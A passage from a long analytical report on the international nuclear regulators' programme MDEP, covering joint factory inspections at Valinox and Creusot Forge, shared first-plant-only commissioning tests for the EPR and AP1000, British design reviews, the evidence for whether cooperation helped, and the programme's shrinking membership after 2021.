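| Multinational inspection | Inspectors from at least two other regulators work in the team and help set its scope | The lead regulator's | Whichever regulator issues the finding |
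| Sharing national results | Read the report afterwards | The inspecting regulator's | The inspecting regulator |

Witnesses may ask questions to help them understand, but they must not influence the outcome. They attend partly to study the lead regulator's methods, and the protocol recommends that they write a short report comparing those methods with their own.

Foreign inspectors can join a factory inspection only if the supplier consents, and the lead regulator must ask the supplier before confirming their places. A supplier with something to hide could therefore keep the inspection team small, although a refusal would probably make the regulators more suspicious.

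As the group matured, members also began to share the results of inspections they had carried out alone. This is by far the cheapest arrangement, but a regulator that reads a foreign report sees only what the inspectors chose to record, and it cannot ask the factory for another file.

### From planning to closure at Valinox

The first multinational inspection took place from 7 to 11 July 2014 at Valinox Nuclear, a maker of steam generator tubes in Montbard, France. Four American, two British and two French inspectors visited. On 18 June the NRC had told the company's quality manager that it planned to lead the inspection and would use MDEP's quality criteria as a guide, according to the NRC's *Multinational Design Evaluation Program Vendor Inspection of Valinox Nucleaire* (2014).

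The team checked the company against 15 criteria, ranging from document control to safety culture. MDEP's *Assessment of Multinational Vendor Inspection of Valinox Nuclear* (2015) describes four "nonconformances":

- Valinox stored safety-related records in an inadequate place.
- It had not recorded what it did about surface flaws on some raw metal it received. Its inspections were also inadequate when it corrected an earlier problem with checks on heat treatment.
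- Its temperature limits for heat treatment did not allow for errors in the measuring instruments. If a thermometer can be five degrees out, a reading just inside the limit may mean that the metal was outside it.
- It had carried out an internal audit late and left parts of it unfinished.

The NRC sent its report on 26 August 2014, and Valinox replied on 10 October with the corrections it had made. The NRC asked for more detail in November, received it the following May and closed the matter on 4 August 2015, nearly thirteen months after the week-long inspection. Only the lead regulator had to do this follow-up.

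The American inspection of Valinox gave French inspectors a close look at a French factory. Valinox supplied the French market, but ASN did not inspect it directly and was unlikely ever to lead an inspection there. MDEP reported that the French inspectors gained useful insights, but did not mention any action by ASN or ONR as a result.

### Why the regulators gave up common inspection rules

The 15 criteria were meant to give every country the same inspection standard. According to MDEP's *Establishment of Common QA/QM Criteria for the Multinational Vendor Inspection* (2015), they drew on international standards and on the group's survey, which had used the American quality rules as its template. The NRC easily restated the findings at Valinox as breaches of American regulations. MDEP warned that this might be harder for a lead regulator whose rules were less like the American ones.

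Under the 2014 protocol, multinational teams worked to the common criteria, and each regulator attached its own findings to the report. A regulator whose law required a fixed national procedure was not supposed to take part. The 2020 protocol, citing lessons from earlier inspections, replaced the common criteria with the lead regulator's full national procedure as the basis for inspections. If a British inspector on a French-led team finds something that breaks only British rules, the British regulator, ONR, now has to report and pursue it separately.

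The change was probably unavoidable, because a regulator that orders a company to correct something has to cite a rule the company must obey, and the MDEP criteria were not binding. As with engineering codes, regulators could learn from one another's rules but still had to enforce their own.

### What went wrong at Creusot Forge

The most serious test of factory inspection came at Creusot Forge, an Areva plant that made large steel parts for reactors around the world. Steel it made for the Flamanville 3 reactor vessel contained too much carbon, which makes steel less able to resist a spreading crack. The plant had also kept internal records that differed from the ones it gave customers.

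Areva reported the carbon problem in late 2014, according to Greenpeace's *French Carbon Anomaly Correlation to Japanese Nuclear Power Plants* (2016). EDF had begun building Flamanville 3 about seven years earlier. Areva also reported the record-keeping problem, which it found by reviewing its own archives. Among its thousands of files on forgings delivered worldwide, it found 400 "marked" files containing documents that did not match the final documentation supplied with the part, according to Kendzia and Ortega-Luciano's *Trip Report* (2017).

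Earlier inspections had evidently missed the discrepancies, since parts with marked files had gone to four American plants and Areva did not write to the buyers until March 2016. Inspectors check a factory's procedures and a sample of its records, and a customer checks the file that comes with the part. If that file is complete and consistent, neither has much reason to suspect that a second version exists. Having more countries on the inspection team would not have helped unless someone had thought to compare the two versions.

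ASN led a multinational inspection of the plant from 28 November to 2 December 2016. Three ASN inspectors worked with two each from Britain, China and the United States, and one each from Canada and Finland. They read documents, interviewed staff, watched forging and examined how Areva supervised the plant. ASN published a letter about the inspection on 1 February 2017.

For the NRC's two inspectors, Thomas Kendzia and Jonathan Ortega-Luciano, the visit was also a chance to check parts already installed at home. They reviewed six discrepancy notices for three of the four American plants:

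- A replacement reactor vessel head for Arkansas Nuclear One Unit 2 contained less aluminium and nickel than Creusot's own specification required, but it met the American engineering code.
- Two shells for the pressuriser at Millstone Unit 2 had gone through a third heat treatment, which Creusot's procedure did not allow. The American code set no limit on the number of treatments.
- Workers had reshaped three steam generator shells for V.C. Summer Unit 1 at the wrong temperature, one too hot and two too cold. They later heat-treated the shells to relieve stress.

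In every case Areva had judged the part acceptable because it passed its final mechanical tests, and the inspectors found this reasonable. Their conclusion is reassuring but not entirely independent, because the test results came from Creusot, and doubts about Creusot's records had prompted the inspection. Creusot was presumably more candid in the marked files, though, than in the ones customers saw. None of the six notices concerned the fourth plant, Beaver Valley Unit 1, although it also had a marked file.

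This is still the clearest example of one country's inspection helping another country's regulator. ASN had the authority to get the team into the plant, and the NRC knew which parts had gone to American reactors and which code they had to meet. Areva later gave the NRC a list of the American components that contained Creusot forgings, and the NRC kept working with ASN as Areva reviewed the remaining files.

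ASN also coordinated a later multinational inspection at a Framatome plant. The inspectors focused on the plant's quality improvement plans. According to ASN, the measures were proportionate to the problems and had already brought improvements, and the inspectors had no noteworthy findings.

The working group also took up safety culture among suppliers and the wider problem of false or substandard parts. A common position from MDEP (2021) gives regulators high-level guidance on reporting counterfeit, fraudulent and suspect items and sharing information about them. Events at Creusot may have made this more urgent, but the criteria used at Valinox in 2014 already covered such items. The group closed under MDEP at the end of 2021 and was due to move to the NEA's standing committee of regulators in 2023.

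### When a later plant may skip a test

Before a new reactor enters service, its licensee carries out a long series of commissioning tests. Some check that workers built the plant correctly, and these have to be done at every plant. Others check whether a new design feature works as the engineers predicted. If it works at the first plant, repeating the test at an identical one may add little.

A first-plant-only test is one that the licensee of the first unit performs and licensees of later units rely on. The EPR's owners and operators raised the idea with regulators at a workshop in China in June 2013. They argued that some tests need special instruments, put severe loads on equipment or take a long time. The EPR group surveyed its members and drafted a common position. The other design groups realised that it would suit their reactors too, so MDEP published it as a generic position in May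 2016.

The current version, MDEP's *Common Position addressing First-Plant-Only-Tests (FPOT)* (2018), known as CP-STC-01, has 21 preconditions. The most important are these:

- The later plant's licensee must assess the test and decide that it can rely on the result before it applies to its regulator.
- It must show that no difference in design, manufacture, installation, operating conditions or engineering codes affects the result.
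- Quality assurance at the first plant, including the calibration of instruments, must satisfy the later plant's requirements.
- The licensee must have access to all the data it needs, and its regulator must receive the justification, the test programme and the results.
- The licensee and its regulator must have a chance to witness the test.
- If the test concerns a critical safety function, such as keeping water in the reactor circuit, an independent panel of experts must oversee it and report on whether the result applies elsewhere.
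- The vendor must explain afterwards why nobody needs to repeat the test, and must disclose any unexpected behaviour even if the result was a pass.
- Each plant must still carry out the tests that check its own manufacturing and installation.

If a plant meets all 21 conditions, it may take credit for the test in any country in the relevant working group, but the national regulator still decides. The licensee of a project that starts after the test cannot witness it, so it has to make a stronger case on the other conditions. CP-STC-01 also says that such a project cannot meet the last condition on the list. This looks like a numbering mistake, since nothing prevents a new plant from testing its own equipment.

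### The vibration test at Taishan 1

The EPR's first candidate was a test of the structures inside the reactor vessel, which guide the cooling water and hold the fuel and control rods in place. Fast-flowing water makes these structures vibrate, and too much vibration can wear or crack them. Engineers fit temporary sensors, run the main pumps in various combinations and measure the vibration in four plant states, from cold to hot shutdown. Fitting and removing the sensors is slow and could damage the structures. The vessel contains no fuel during the test, so the test gives no direct information about the fuel, which was damaged at Taishan 1 in 2021.

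Olkiluoto 3 was supposed to be tested first, and its builders had already installed the sensors when delays there made Taishan 1 the lead plant. In March 2017, inspectors from ASN, ONR and STUK watched the test at Taishan 1. EDF, TVO and NNB GenCo, the company building Hinkley Point C, also sent people. MDEP's *Technical Report on First-Plant-Only-Tests (FPOT) Considered for EPR* (2018) says that the Chinese regulator shared its inspection process and results very openly.

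The visitors checked how the Chinese prepared and controlled the test. They did not examine the data or assess whether the test was technically adequate, which was left to each country. They concluded that quality control was adequate and that there was no fundamental reason why later EPRs could not use the results, provided that each licensee justified this to its own regulator.

Framatome reported in October 2017 that the vibrations were acceptable except in the control rod guide assemblies, where they unexpectedly exceeded the limit. After comparing the measurements with results from a full-scale mock-up, the company concluded that the weight of the temporary sensors had distorted the readings. It still considered Taishan 1 a valid prototype for the other EPRs. The explanation is plausible, but Framatome, as the vendor, had an interest in discounting measurements that exceeded the limit.

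By June 2018 no other EPR had skipped the test. Olkiluoto 3 had repeated it because the sensors were already in place and TVO could not be sure of getting the Chinese results in time. The Olkiluoto results appeared acceptable, though Framatome had not yet issued its report. EDF and NNB GenCo planned to ask their regulators for credit at Flamanville 3 and Hinkley Point C. But EDF had decided to measure the guide assemblies again at Flamanville, which was a sensible way to deal with the one result in doubt.

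To get credit, both companies would have to show that their reactors matched Taishan 1 in geometry, component characteristics and water flow. Hinkley's design has a longer pipe leading to each main pump, which Areva considered insignificant. Differences between the plants mattered more for some of the other tests Areva had proposed in 2013. One test involved stopping and restarting a main pump at 40% power. Because Olkiluoto controlled the water level in its steam generators differently from Flamanville and Taishan, Areva thought a single test could serve all the plants only with an extra evaluation of the water level.

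The visit to Taishan also exposed some practical problems. In its 2018 revision, MDEP advised hosts to settle confidentiality agreements early and in English, send documents before the visit, and have translators available.

### Nine tests that Vogtle did not repeat

Sharing went much further with the AP1000. The reactor's design documents listed seven tests for the first plant only and two for the first three plants. Operators successfully carried out all nine at Sanmen 1 in China and repeated the two three-plant tests at Sanmen 2 and Haiyang 1. Southern Nuclear, the licensee for Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, originally planned to perform the tests itself, but in August 2018 it began asking the NRC to accept the Chinese results instead. The NRC approved all four of its requests, according to MDEP's *Technical Report on Lessons Learnt from Implementation of the Common Position* (2021).

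| NRC approval | Tests that Vogtle 3 and 4 could skip | Where the tests took place |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January 2019 | Heating of the large water tank inside the containment; vibration of the vessel internals | Sanmen 1 |
| 22 January 2019 | Circulation of hot water through the core make-up tanks | Sanmen 1 and 2, Haiyang 1 |
| 22 October 2019 | Release of steam through the automatic depressurisation system | Sanmen 1 and 2, Haiyang 1 |
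| 10 December 2019 | Natural circulation through the passive heat exchanger; natural circulation through the steam generators; core measurements with a control rod cluster out of line with its group; changes in power to follow demand | Sanmen 1 |
| 2 January 2020 | Layering of hot and cold water in the pipe to the pressuriser | Sanmen 1 |

Southern Nuclear had to show that the Chinese and American units shared the same standard design and that, for each test, no change made during construction would alter the result. It checked that the equipment was the same, which was easier because Westinghouse had bought much of it for all six units. It also had to show that the Chinese quality assurance rules covered everything the American ones required, and that the testers had properly investigated any anomalies.

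The purpose of the tests also helped. Westinghouse's documents describe them as measuring a physical characteristic of the design that "will not change from plant to plant". For example, they established whether water would circulate as predicted without pumps. Other tests checked the workmanship at Vogtle.

MDEP then compared the American decisions with its 21 preconditions. Vogtle had met eleven, partly met two and not met three, and the other five did not apply. The three unmet preconditions required an independent panel of experts, a statement from the vendor that the tests need not be repeated, and consideration of the experience operators would lose by not doing them. One of the partly met preconditions was the chance to witness the tests. Southern Nuclear applied too late to see them all, but two of its staff watched testing at Sanmen 2, and NRC inspectors saw several tests at Sanmen.

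The plant that benefited most from first-plant tests did not fully follow the procedure designed for them. The EPR regulators had prepared carefully, but by mid-2018 their work had not spared any plant a test. Similarity between the plants seems to have mattered more than observing the tests. Unlike the EPRs, the AP1000s were close copies of each other with much the same equipment.

The regulators on the AP1000 group thought the common position remained adequate but recommended loosening it. They wanted to make the expert panel optional and stop treating a vendor's statement as essential. They also suggested possibly deleting the condition on operators' experience, since operators already get thorough training and take part in many other tests. Finally, they suggested clarifying that a regulator must be able to verify the data but doesn't have to keep a copy. The NRC had reviewed the Chinese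 test reports without asking anyone to submit them, which avoided some of the difficulties of transferring confidential documents.

Most of these changes are reasonable, but the case against the panel is weak. MDEP's main arguments were that American regulations did not require one and that Southern Nuclear had applied too late for one to be arranged. Neither argument shows that independent experts would have had nothing to add. Two of the nine tests concerned the make-up tanks and the depressurisation system, which help keep the core covered with water in an accident, and CP-STC-01 had called for a panel in that kind of case.

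## National decisions and the evidence that cooperation helped

The NRC approved the AP1000 design years before it let Vogtle skip nine tests. Like the other regulators in the programme, it carried out its own design review. If cooperation saved much time or made reactors safer, these national reviews should show it.

### Eight reviews of two designs

| Design and country | Start | Main decisions | Time taken |
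|---|---|---|---|
| AP1000, US | Application in 2002, amended design in 2007 | Certified in 2005, amendment approved in December 2011 | Nearly four years, then over four |
| AP1000, Britain | July 2007 | Interim acceptance in December 2011, final acceptance in March 2017 | Nearly ten years, with a long pause |
| AP1000, China | Before 2009 | Construction permitted in 2009, first unit allowed to operate in 2018 | About nine years between the two decisions |
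| EPR, Finland | Construction application in 2004, operating application in 2016 | Construction licence in 2005, operating licence in March 2019 | About one year, then three |
| EPR, France | Application in 2006 | Construction decree in 2007, start-up authorised in 2024 | About one year, then 17 more to start-up |
| EPR, Britain | July 2007 | Design accepted in December 2012 | Nearly five and a half years |
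| EPR, China | Before construction began in 2009 | First unit allowed to operate in 2018 | About nine years from the start of construction |
| EPR, US | December 2007 | None; review suspended in 2015 | Over seven years, unfinished |

These periods cannot be ranked because the decisions differ. The British reviews dealt with a design on paper, while the later decisions in China, Finland and France could be made only after the plants were built. MDEP oversimplified in its closure report for the EPR group when it credited the Chinese, Finnish, French and British regulators with granting construction and operating licences. In 2021 Flamanville 3 was still three years from starting, Hinkley Point C was under construction, and in Finland the government grants licences rather than the regulator.

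### The AP1000 in Britain

The British review of the AP1000 shows that an American approval did little to satisfy regulators elsewhere. A company seeking British acceptance must submit a safety report arguing that the risks are as low as reasonably practicable. Westinghouse sent its first version in December 2008. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) in its *Summary of the GDA issue close-out assessment of the Westinghouse Electric Company* (2017), the report was not a coherent safety case and relied too heavily on a European edition of the document written for the NRC. A revision four months later made only editorial corrections. ONR reminded the company that neither the American document nor the European one dealt with British requirements, but found that the next version, in December 2009, still relied too heavily on those documents. Westinghouse submitted a consolidated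 report in March 2011, too late for ONR to assess in that phase of the review.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gave the design interim acceptance that December, with 51 issues still open. ONR's *Summary of the detailed design assessment of the Westinghouse Electric Company LLC* (2011) explains why the work took longer than planned. ONR was short of staff at first and spread them over as many as four designs, and the companies struggled to understand what a British safety case required. The Fukushima accident then delayed the conclusions by about six months. Better exchanges with foreign regulators could have done little to prevent most of these problems.

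The timeline in the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *AP1000®* shows that Westinghouse then stopped work on the review until August 2014. It resumed after a developer, NuGen, announced plans for three AP1000s at Moorside in Cumbria. ONR accepted the design in March 2017, almost ten years after the review began and in the same month that Westinghouse declared bankruptcy. The British project was later cancelled, and no AP1000 has been built in Britain.

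ONR started reviewing both the EPR and Westinghouse's AP1000 in July 2007, belonged to an MDEP group for each reactor and gave both designs interim acceptance in December 2011. EDF and Areva then had 31 open issues, compared with 51 for Westinghouse, and continued without a pause. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (2013) announced that they had closed all 31 to its satisfaction by December 2012. The two final decisions came more than four years apart mainly because EDF was preparing to build in Britain, while Westinghouse, for a time, had no customer there.

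### Changes that only one country required

Four Westinghouse engineers describe several British changes in Friedman, Iddings and colleagues (2016), in *AP1000® Plant United Kingdom Generic Design Assessment (GDA) Closeout Efforts*:

- If operators have to abandon the main control room, they can shut the reactor down from another room. ONR expected the displays and controls there to meet Britain's highest safety class, and the standard plant's were one class lower.
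- In part of the standard plant's spent fuel pool, preventing a chain reaction depends partly on boron in the water and on how much the fuel has been used. For Britain, Westinghouse chose racks that prevent one through spacing and built-in neutron absorbers alone.
- The backup control system got two more automatic signals. One starts a passive cooling system after a small leak, and the other guards against the boron in the reactor water becoming too dilute during shutdown.
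- After Fukushima, Westinghouse added watertight doors to protect the most important batteries. It also fitted LED lamps in the control room, so that the batteries could power communications for longer.

ONR had obtained other changes by 2011, including a taller exhaust stack, extra ventilation filters and a backup control system that used conventional electronics instead of complex programmable chips.

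Westinghouse regarded the post-Fukushima changes as extra margin that its safety goals did not require, but British law can require improvements beyond any numerical target. Outsiders cannot easily judge the value of the changes because neither ONR's summaries nor the Westinghouse paper gives the cost of each change or the amount of risk it removed.

In the AP1000 group, too, some members' rules set out exactly how a company must do something, while others left the method open. MDEP found that such differences could change parts of the design from country to country.

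The EPR's design also changed from country to country. When Areva applied in the United States, World Nuclear News said the main difference was that the American version had to produce electricity at 60 hertz instead of 50. Unlike the French version, the Finnish and British versions got control-system backups that do not use computers. In Britain, EDF and Areva proposed 82 design changes during the generic assessment and before site licensing, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which had agreed to 28 of them by the end of the main assessment. Some came from experience at other EPR projects, so the total is not a count of changes that British regulators demanded. ONR also cited figures from Hinkley Point C's developer for one later phase of detailed design, in which only 7% of modifications had a significant impact, including those that mattered only for cost or schedule.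 Although the figures come from the company, they give some support to ONR's view that it was not the main source of redesign.

### The unfinished American review of the EPR

Areva submitted its application for the U.S. EPR to the NRC on 11 December 2007. World Nuclear News reported that adapting the design and preparing the 12,000-page application had cost $200 million and required about 325 engineers and 55 support staff. Areva expected the application to be the most complete the NRC had ever received, because it was already building two EPRs in Europe.

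The NRC never reached a decision. It suspended the review at Areva's request in 2015 and left the EPR group the following year. The reason was probably commercial, since no American project that depended on the design was going ahead. The EPR group had discussed the reactor for seven years by then, but it could not keep a national review going once the applicant lost interest. Other regulators had already drawn on the work, so it was not entirely wasted.

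### Did cooperation save time?

In 2005 Diaz forecast net savings after an initial outlay of two full-time posts, but the NRC's commitment grew. Reyes reported 2.7 full-time posts and $100,000 for 2008, and a request for 3.9 posts and another $100,000 for 2009. This does not disprove the forecast, because savings would have appeared in the budgets for design reviews. The commissioners had asked for the expected benefits as well as the costs, but Reyes gave figures only for the costs. For benefits, he reported that the staff expected "efficiency gains".

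A full design review is far larger. ONR spent 29,000 days on the AP1000, or about 130 years of work for one person at 220 days a year. It assessed 3,300 documents and asked 2,003 questions. Its work cost about £23 million up to the interim decision, including £7.5 million for contractors. Closing the remaining issues cost about £11.5 million for ONR's own staff and £2.5 million for contractors, bringing the total to about £37 million.

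Assessing the EPR cost slightly less. In slides published by the International Radiation Protection Association (IRPA), the British regulator estimated its charges at £25 million per reactor design up to interim acceptance, plus £7 million to finish assessing the EPR. *EPR design cleared for UK construction*, an article in the trade magazine Power Systems Design, gives a figure of about £35 million per design. The reactor companies paid these charges.

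The programme took little staff time compared with reviews of this size. If an American review took as much work as the British one, saving 3% of the work on a single design would have made up for the 3.9 posts for 2009. The programme's full staff time was somewhat higher, because Reyes planned to run most activities through existing budgets, and specialists' time in the subgroups probably counted as ordinary review work. Even so, the programme could have saved as much work as it required without making any review noticeably shorter.

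Judging by the number of meetings ONR held, cooperation seems to have added to the basic work of a review and replaced little of it. During the detailed assessment that ended in 2011, ONR held about 70 meetings with foreign regulators, which it called "most valuable", and 400 technical meetings with Westinghouse. Between 2014 and 2017 it attended five meetings of the AP1000 group and about 1,020 with Westinghouse. Counting meetings is a crude measure, however, since a single warning from abroad can save months.

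Timing reduced the savings further. By the time ONR resumed its AP1000 review, the American and Chinese regulators had already finished the equivalent stage. ONR reported that much of what it learned at the later meetings concerned construction and commissioning. That information would have been useful at Moorside but could not shorten the design review.

### Findings that changed another country's review

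The evidence on safety is better, because ONR describes particular cases. The most important case concerned the AP1000's passive cooling. After some faults, a heat exchanger inside a large water tank removes heat from the reactor. The tank water boils, the steam condenses on the containment wall, and the condensed water is supposed to drain back into the tank. If too much water is lost on the way, the tank level falls and the heat exchanger stops working properly.

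During its main assessment, ONR objected that Westinghouse had not justified its assumption about these losses. The problem applied to AP1000s everywhere. Westinghouse carried out physical tests, changed the plant and its methods of analysis, and revised its claims about how long passive systems could keep the reactor safely shut down. The regulators discussed the work at several MDEP meetings, and ONR considered its own evaluation and the NRC's very influential in getting Westinghouse to find an adequate solution.

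The group's discussions of the subject helped the British review, but the group did not publish its common position until October 2018, about 19 months after ONR had accepted the design.

In another case, ONR found a possible breach of the American engineering code when it checked Westinghouse's evidence that the reactor's major vessels complied. The NRC had already certified the reactor, and the problem could have affected plants under construction. ONR used the MDEP meetings to warn the other regulators quickly, and Westinghouse could explain its corrective action to all of them at once. ONR and the NRC then held calls and arranged complementary inspections at the company's American headquarters.

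ONR also received information from the NRC. Westinghouse ran one test programme for the squib valves in the Chinese and American plants, and relied on the same tests in its British submission. NRC staff observed some of ONR's meetings with the company and sent ONR their final report on the tests. The NRC also told ONR that commissioning tests in China had revealed a new source of debris that might block the screens through which cooling water recirculates. Simulator trials had also shown that some of the human error rates assumed in the AP1000's risk calculations were no longer justified.

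The programme's share of the credit for these exchanges is difficult to judge. The news about debris and human error came through direct contact between ONR and the NRC, and MDEP itself noted that meetings between two regulators had been very useful to the AP1000 group. Those meetings took place under separate agreements and led to exchanges of inspectors and project managers. ONR and the NRC would very likely have discussed a suspected code breach without MDEP, but ONR wrote that contacts made at MDEP meetings had made those calls easier. Without the programme, China's regulator might have heard later.

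Sharing a finding did not always lead other countries to change their plants. ONR's concern about chain reactions in the spent fuel pool came up at an MDEP meeting in May 2011, but five years later only the British design had the new racks. The other regulators presumably thought that boron and controls on used fuel were good enough.

The two best cases also depended on ONR doing its own review. If Britain had accepted the American certification, ONR would probably not have examined the condensate losses or the vessel calculations so closely.

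### Who has assessed the programme

In its summary of its first fifteen years, MDEP called the exchange of information during design reviews its most effective feature and said it had brought safety issues to light and widened the scope of some reviews. The EPR group reported that regulators could rely partly on one another's conclusions without repeating all the work. None of these accounts gives the hours saved or compares a review with what would have happened without the programme.

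According to the same documents, the largest obstacle to taking part was "other regulatory work of higher priority", and the pandemic made this worse. MDEP also said the working groups' chairs varied in experience and effectiveness, and suggested written guidance for their successors. A chair needs to understand the reactor well enough to see which disagreements matter, so a weak one could waste the time of specialists the regulators had struggled to spare.

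Regulators were also often at different stages of their reviews. One country joined the AP1000 group just as the others were ready to finish. After Westinghouse's bankruptcy, several countries dropped or slowed their plans, and only two regulators attended many of the meetings. In December 2019 the group decided against writing a common position on debris, partly because most members' reviews were too far advanced for one to be useful. Members also had trouble with visas, meetings held in English and plant documents in other languages. Each time a regulator sent someone new, that person had to catch up.

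At a workshop in Atlanta in October 2012, recorded in the Nuclear Energy Agency's *New Reactor Siting, Licensing and Construction Experience* (2013), industry representatives called the programme's work valuable but wanted it to do more to prevent design differences caused by national rules. They cited cooperation between aviation regulators as an example. Other participants replied that nuclear regulation lacks the binding common requirements that aviation has.

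Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who took part in the programme or wanted something from it. ONR's case histories are the most convincing because they specify the problem and what changed, but ONR was defending the quality of its own review. Neither the NRC's inspector general nor any national audit office seems to have published an audit of the programme, and academic studies that measure its effect are hard to find, if any exist. Jaczko's 2007 objections come closest to outside criticism, but he was a member of a participating agency and raised them before most of the working groups existed.

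### Why late EPRs prove little

The long delays at Olkiluoto 3 and Flamanville 3 do not show that joint review failed or slowed the projects. World Nuclear News described Olkiluoto 3 as far behind schedule in December 2007, a month before the EPR working group first met. China's regulator belonged to the same group, and both Taishan reactors were running before either European plant.

Construction also depends on factors outside a design review's control, such as the quality of welding and forging, how complete the drawings are when work begins, and whether the contractors have built anything similar before. The excess carbon in Flamanville's reactor vessel, for example, was a manufacturing problem. Regulators did add some delay when they rejected the original control systems. But safety reviews are meant to get real faults corrected, so that delay is not simply evidence against cooperation.

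There is no fair test of whether cooperation helped, because there are no similar EPR projects whose regulators did not cooperate. The AP1000 projects cannot serve as a comparison, because their regulators also cooperated.

### The fuel damage at Taishan 1

Taishan 1 provides a different kind of test of cooperation. It was the first EPR to operate, so regulators elsewhere had good reason to want early news of any problems. In June 2021 the press reported a problem with its fuel, after Framatome had asked the US government for permission to provide technical help. The Chinese authorities confirmed that a few fuel rods had damaged cladding, the metal tube that holds in the radioactive material. The operator shut the reactor down at the end of July.

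The programme was not well placed to deal with this. MDEP had extended its scope to cover a reactor's first two years of operation, but Taishan 1 had passed that point about six months before the news broke. The EPR group described operating experience as outside its remit. In its closure report, dated 4 October 2021, the group nevertheless wrote that the operation of the two Taishan units had provoked much discussion and that members had shared very valuable lessons. The report's passage on operating experience does not mention the fuel damage.

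China's regulator may have told its colleagues privately before June, which a public report would probably not mention. The information could also have come through EDF, which was the licensee at Flamanville and owned part of the Taishan plant, or through Framatome, which supplied all the EPRs. But there were limits on what licensees could pass on about foreign projects, so what EDF knew as a shareholder might not have reached ASN.

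The episode therefore provides no evidence that the programme gave an early warning, but it does not rule one out. The group's members evidently wanted a better way to deal with operating problems. They cited the lessons from Taishan, and those they expected from the Finnish, French and British reactors, as a main reason to continue their work under the NEA's standing committee. Records of the group's meetings before June 2021 could show what the Chinese regulator had told the other members, but those records are in the restricted part of the MDEP Library.

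## How the membership changed and what other regulators built

The EPR, AP1000 and APR1400 groups closed at the end of 2021. A year later MDEP had six members instead of sixteen, and its chair was Russian. Most of the regulators that led its early work now cooperate in smaller groups. Two of them, the American and British regulators, have agreed to rely on each other's reviews more than MDEP ever attempted.

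### How the first phase ended

The Policy Group decided in 2019 to restructure the programme. According to the NEA's *Multinational Design Evaluation Programme Annual Report* (2026) for July 2021 to June 2023, it approved plans in October 2020 to close the three groups, whose planned work was nearly done, and confirmed the closures at its last meeting, in December 2021. It kept the groups on Russia's VVER and China's HPR1000 because several regulators were still reviewing those designs or overseeing construction.

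In January 2022 a single Management Board replaced both the Policy Group and the Steering Technical Committee. The conditions for membership stayed the same, and regulators still had to share information and help pay for the programme. The new structure initially had no groups on issues common to several designs.

Some of the closed groups' work moved to the NEA's standing committee of regulators. The inspection group became part of the committee's working group on supply chains in 2023. The NEA's report gives inconsistent accounts of what became of the EPR regulators' plan to continue under the committee. In one, the committee's group on reactor oversight has taken over the work, and in the other, the EPR regulators are still exploring a forum of their own.

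### From sixteen members to six

| Date | Who left | Members remaining | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Sweden | 15 | Its reactor project had ended |
| Start of 2022 | Canada, France, India, Japan, South Korea, UAE, US | 8 | None given, but most had no design group left |
| 15 June 2022 | Finland | 7 | Cancellation of the Hanhikivi-1 plant |
| End of 2022 | UK | 6 | Cancellation of its HPR1000 project |

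Most of the Western regulators that left the programme were already set to leave before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, so the invasion doesn't explain their departure. In 2021 the Policy Group set up a transition team with a member from every country that would belong to the new structure. When the team first met, on 25 May 2021, those countries were Argentina, China, Finland, Hungary, Russia, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. Of the seven countries missing from the team, six had belonged only to design groups that were closing or had already moved elsewhere. India's absence is harder to explain, because it had also been in the VVER group.

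Finland left the VVER group in May 2022 and the whole programme on 15 June. The NEA attributes both departures to the cancellation of Hanhikivi-1. Without that project, Finland had no reactor to review in either of the remaining groups. The plant was to have a Russian reactor, and the project ended less than three months after the invasion of Ukraine, so the war probably contributed to the cancellation and, indirectly, to Finland's departure.

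Britain left after a project to build a Chinese reactor was cancelled, so the war is not an obvious explanation. The NEA doesn't say why the project was cancelled. Britain's growing unease about Chinese investment in its nuclear industry may have played a part, but that would be a political dispute separate from the war.

The war may better explain why none of the regulators that left has come back, though the evidence is mixed. MDEP now has a group on small reactors, which greatly interest the American, British, Canadian and French regulators, but none of the four belongs to it. However, the American and Canadian regulators were already publishing joint reports on advanced reactors in 2021, so they had an alternative before the invasion. Western countries also kept some contact with Russians afterwards. People from Canada, Finland, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States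 attended an MDEP conference alongside Russians in Antalya, Türkiye, in April 2023.

### A Russian chair

Mark Foy, the head of Britain's ONR, was the last chair of the Policy Group, according to NEA's *Programme to review new reactor designs enters new phase*. At its first meeting, the Management Board unanimously elected Alexey Ferapontov of the Russian regulator Rostechnadzor as its chair.

The NEA's report almost certainly gives the wrong date for this vote. It puts the meeting on 13 December 2022, but lists it before a June 2022 meeting at which the board replaced its vice-chair because Finland had withdrawn. The vote most likely took place on 13 December 2021, the day before the Policy Group's last meeting. If so, the regulators of Finland and Britain helped to elect a Russian chair about ten weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine.

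Ferapontov was still in post when the programme reported on the year to June 2025. By then the NEA listed Russia as a suspended member, but the Russian regulator remained in MDEP and kept the chair, and NEA staff continued to run the secretariat. This is consistent with the programme's rules, which have never required a country to belong to the NEA.

The NEA names the six current members in the body of its report for 2024–25, but the back cover still lists all sixteen.

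### What the remaining members work on

The group for the VVER, a Russian pressurised water reactor, consists of regulators from China, Hungary, Russia and Türkiye. In mid-2025 all four countries had units under construction, including four at Akkuyu in Türkiye. The regulators have published a common position on the reliability of the reactor vessel and other main components, and technical reports on how older VVERs differ. In December 2024 the Management Board gave preliminary approval to two more reports, one on lessons from reviewing companies' preliminary safety reports and one on ways to remove heat from the containment building long after a core has melted. About 100 people from regulators, vendors and other organisations attended the group's workshop in Budapest in April 2025.

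Hungary and Türkiye have the most to gain from this, since Russia already operates the version they are building. But the VVER group has fewer independent views to compare than the EPR group had. Rostechnadzor is the regulator in the vendor's home country, and Russian design organisations often attend the meetings. Finland's STUK, which was the first to question the EPR's control systems, is no longer a member.

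The HPR1000 group had a similar problem. Until Britain left, the members could discuss the questions ONR had raised in its own assessment of the design. Britain's departure left Argentina, China and South Africa, and only China had projects advanced enough to provide much experience. In June 2025 China had five HPR1000s in operation and 17 under construction. Argentina had signed a contract in 2022 but was not building one, and South Africa had not chosen a reactor. In September 2024 the Management Board asked the group to review its achievements and consider what to do next, and a closure report followed in 2026.

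Two new groups deal with types of reactor instead of single designs. The NEA's *Multinational Design Evaluation Programme Annual Report* (2026) for July 2023 to June 2024 describes how the members prepared them with open workshops, each of which drew participants from more than 20 countries. Both groups first met in November 2024:

- Argentina, China, Russia and South Africa work on high-temperature gas-cooled reactors, which use helium instead of water to carry heat from the fuel. China already operates one. The group chose fuel testing and the selection of materials as priorities.
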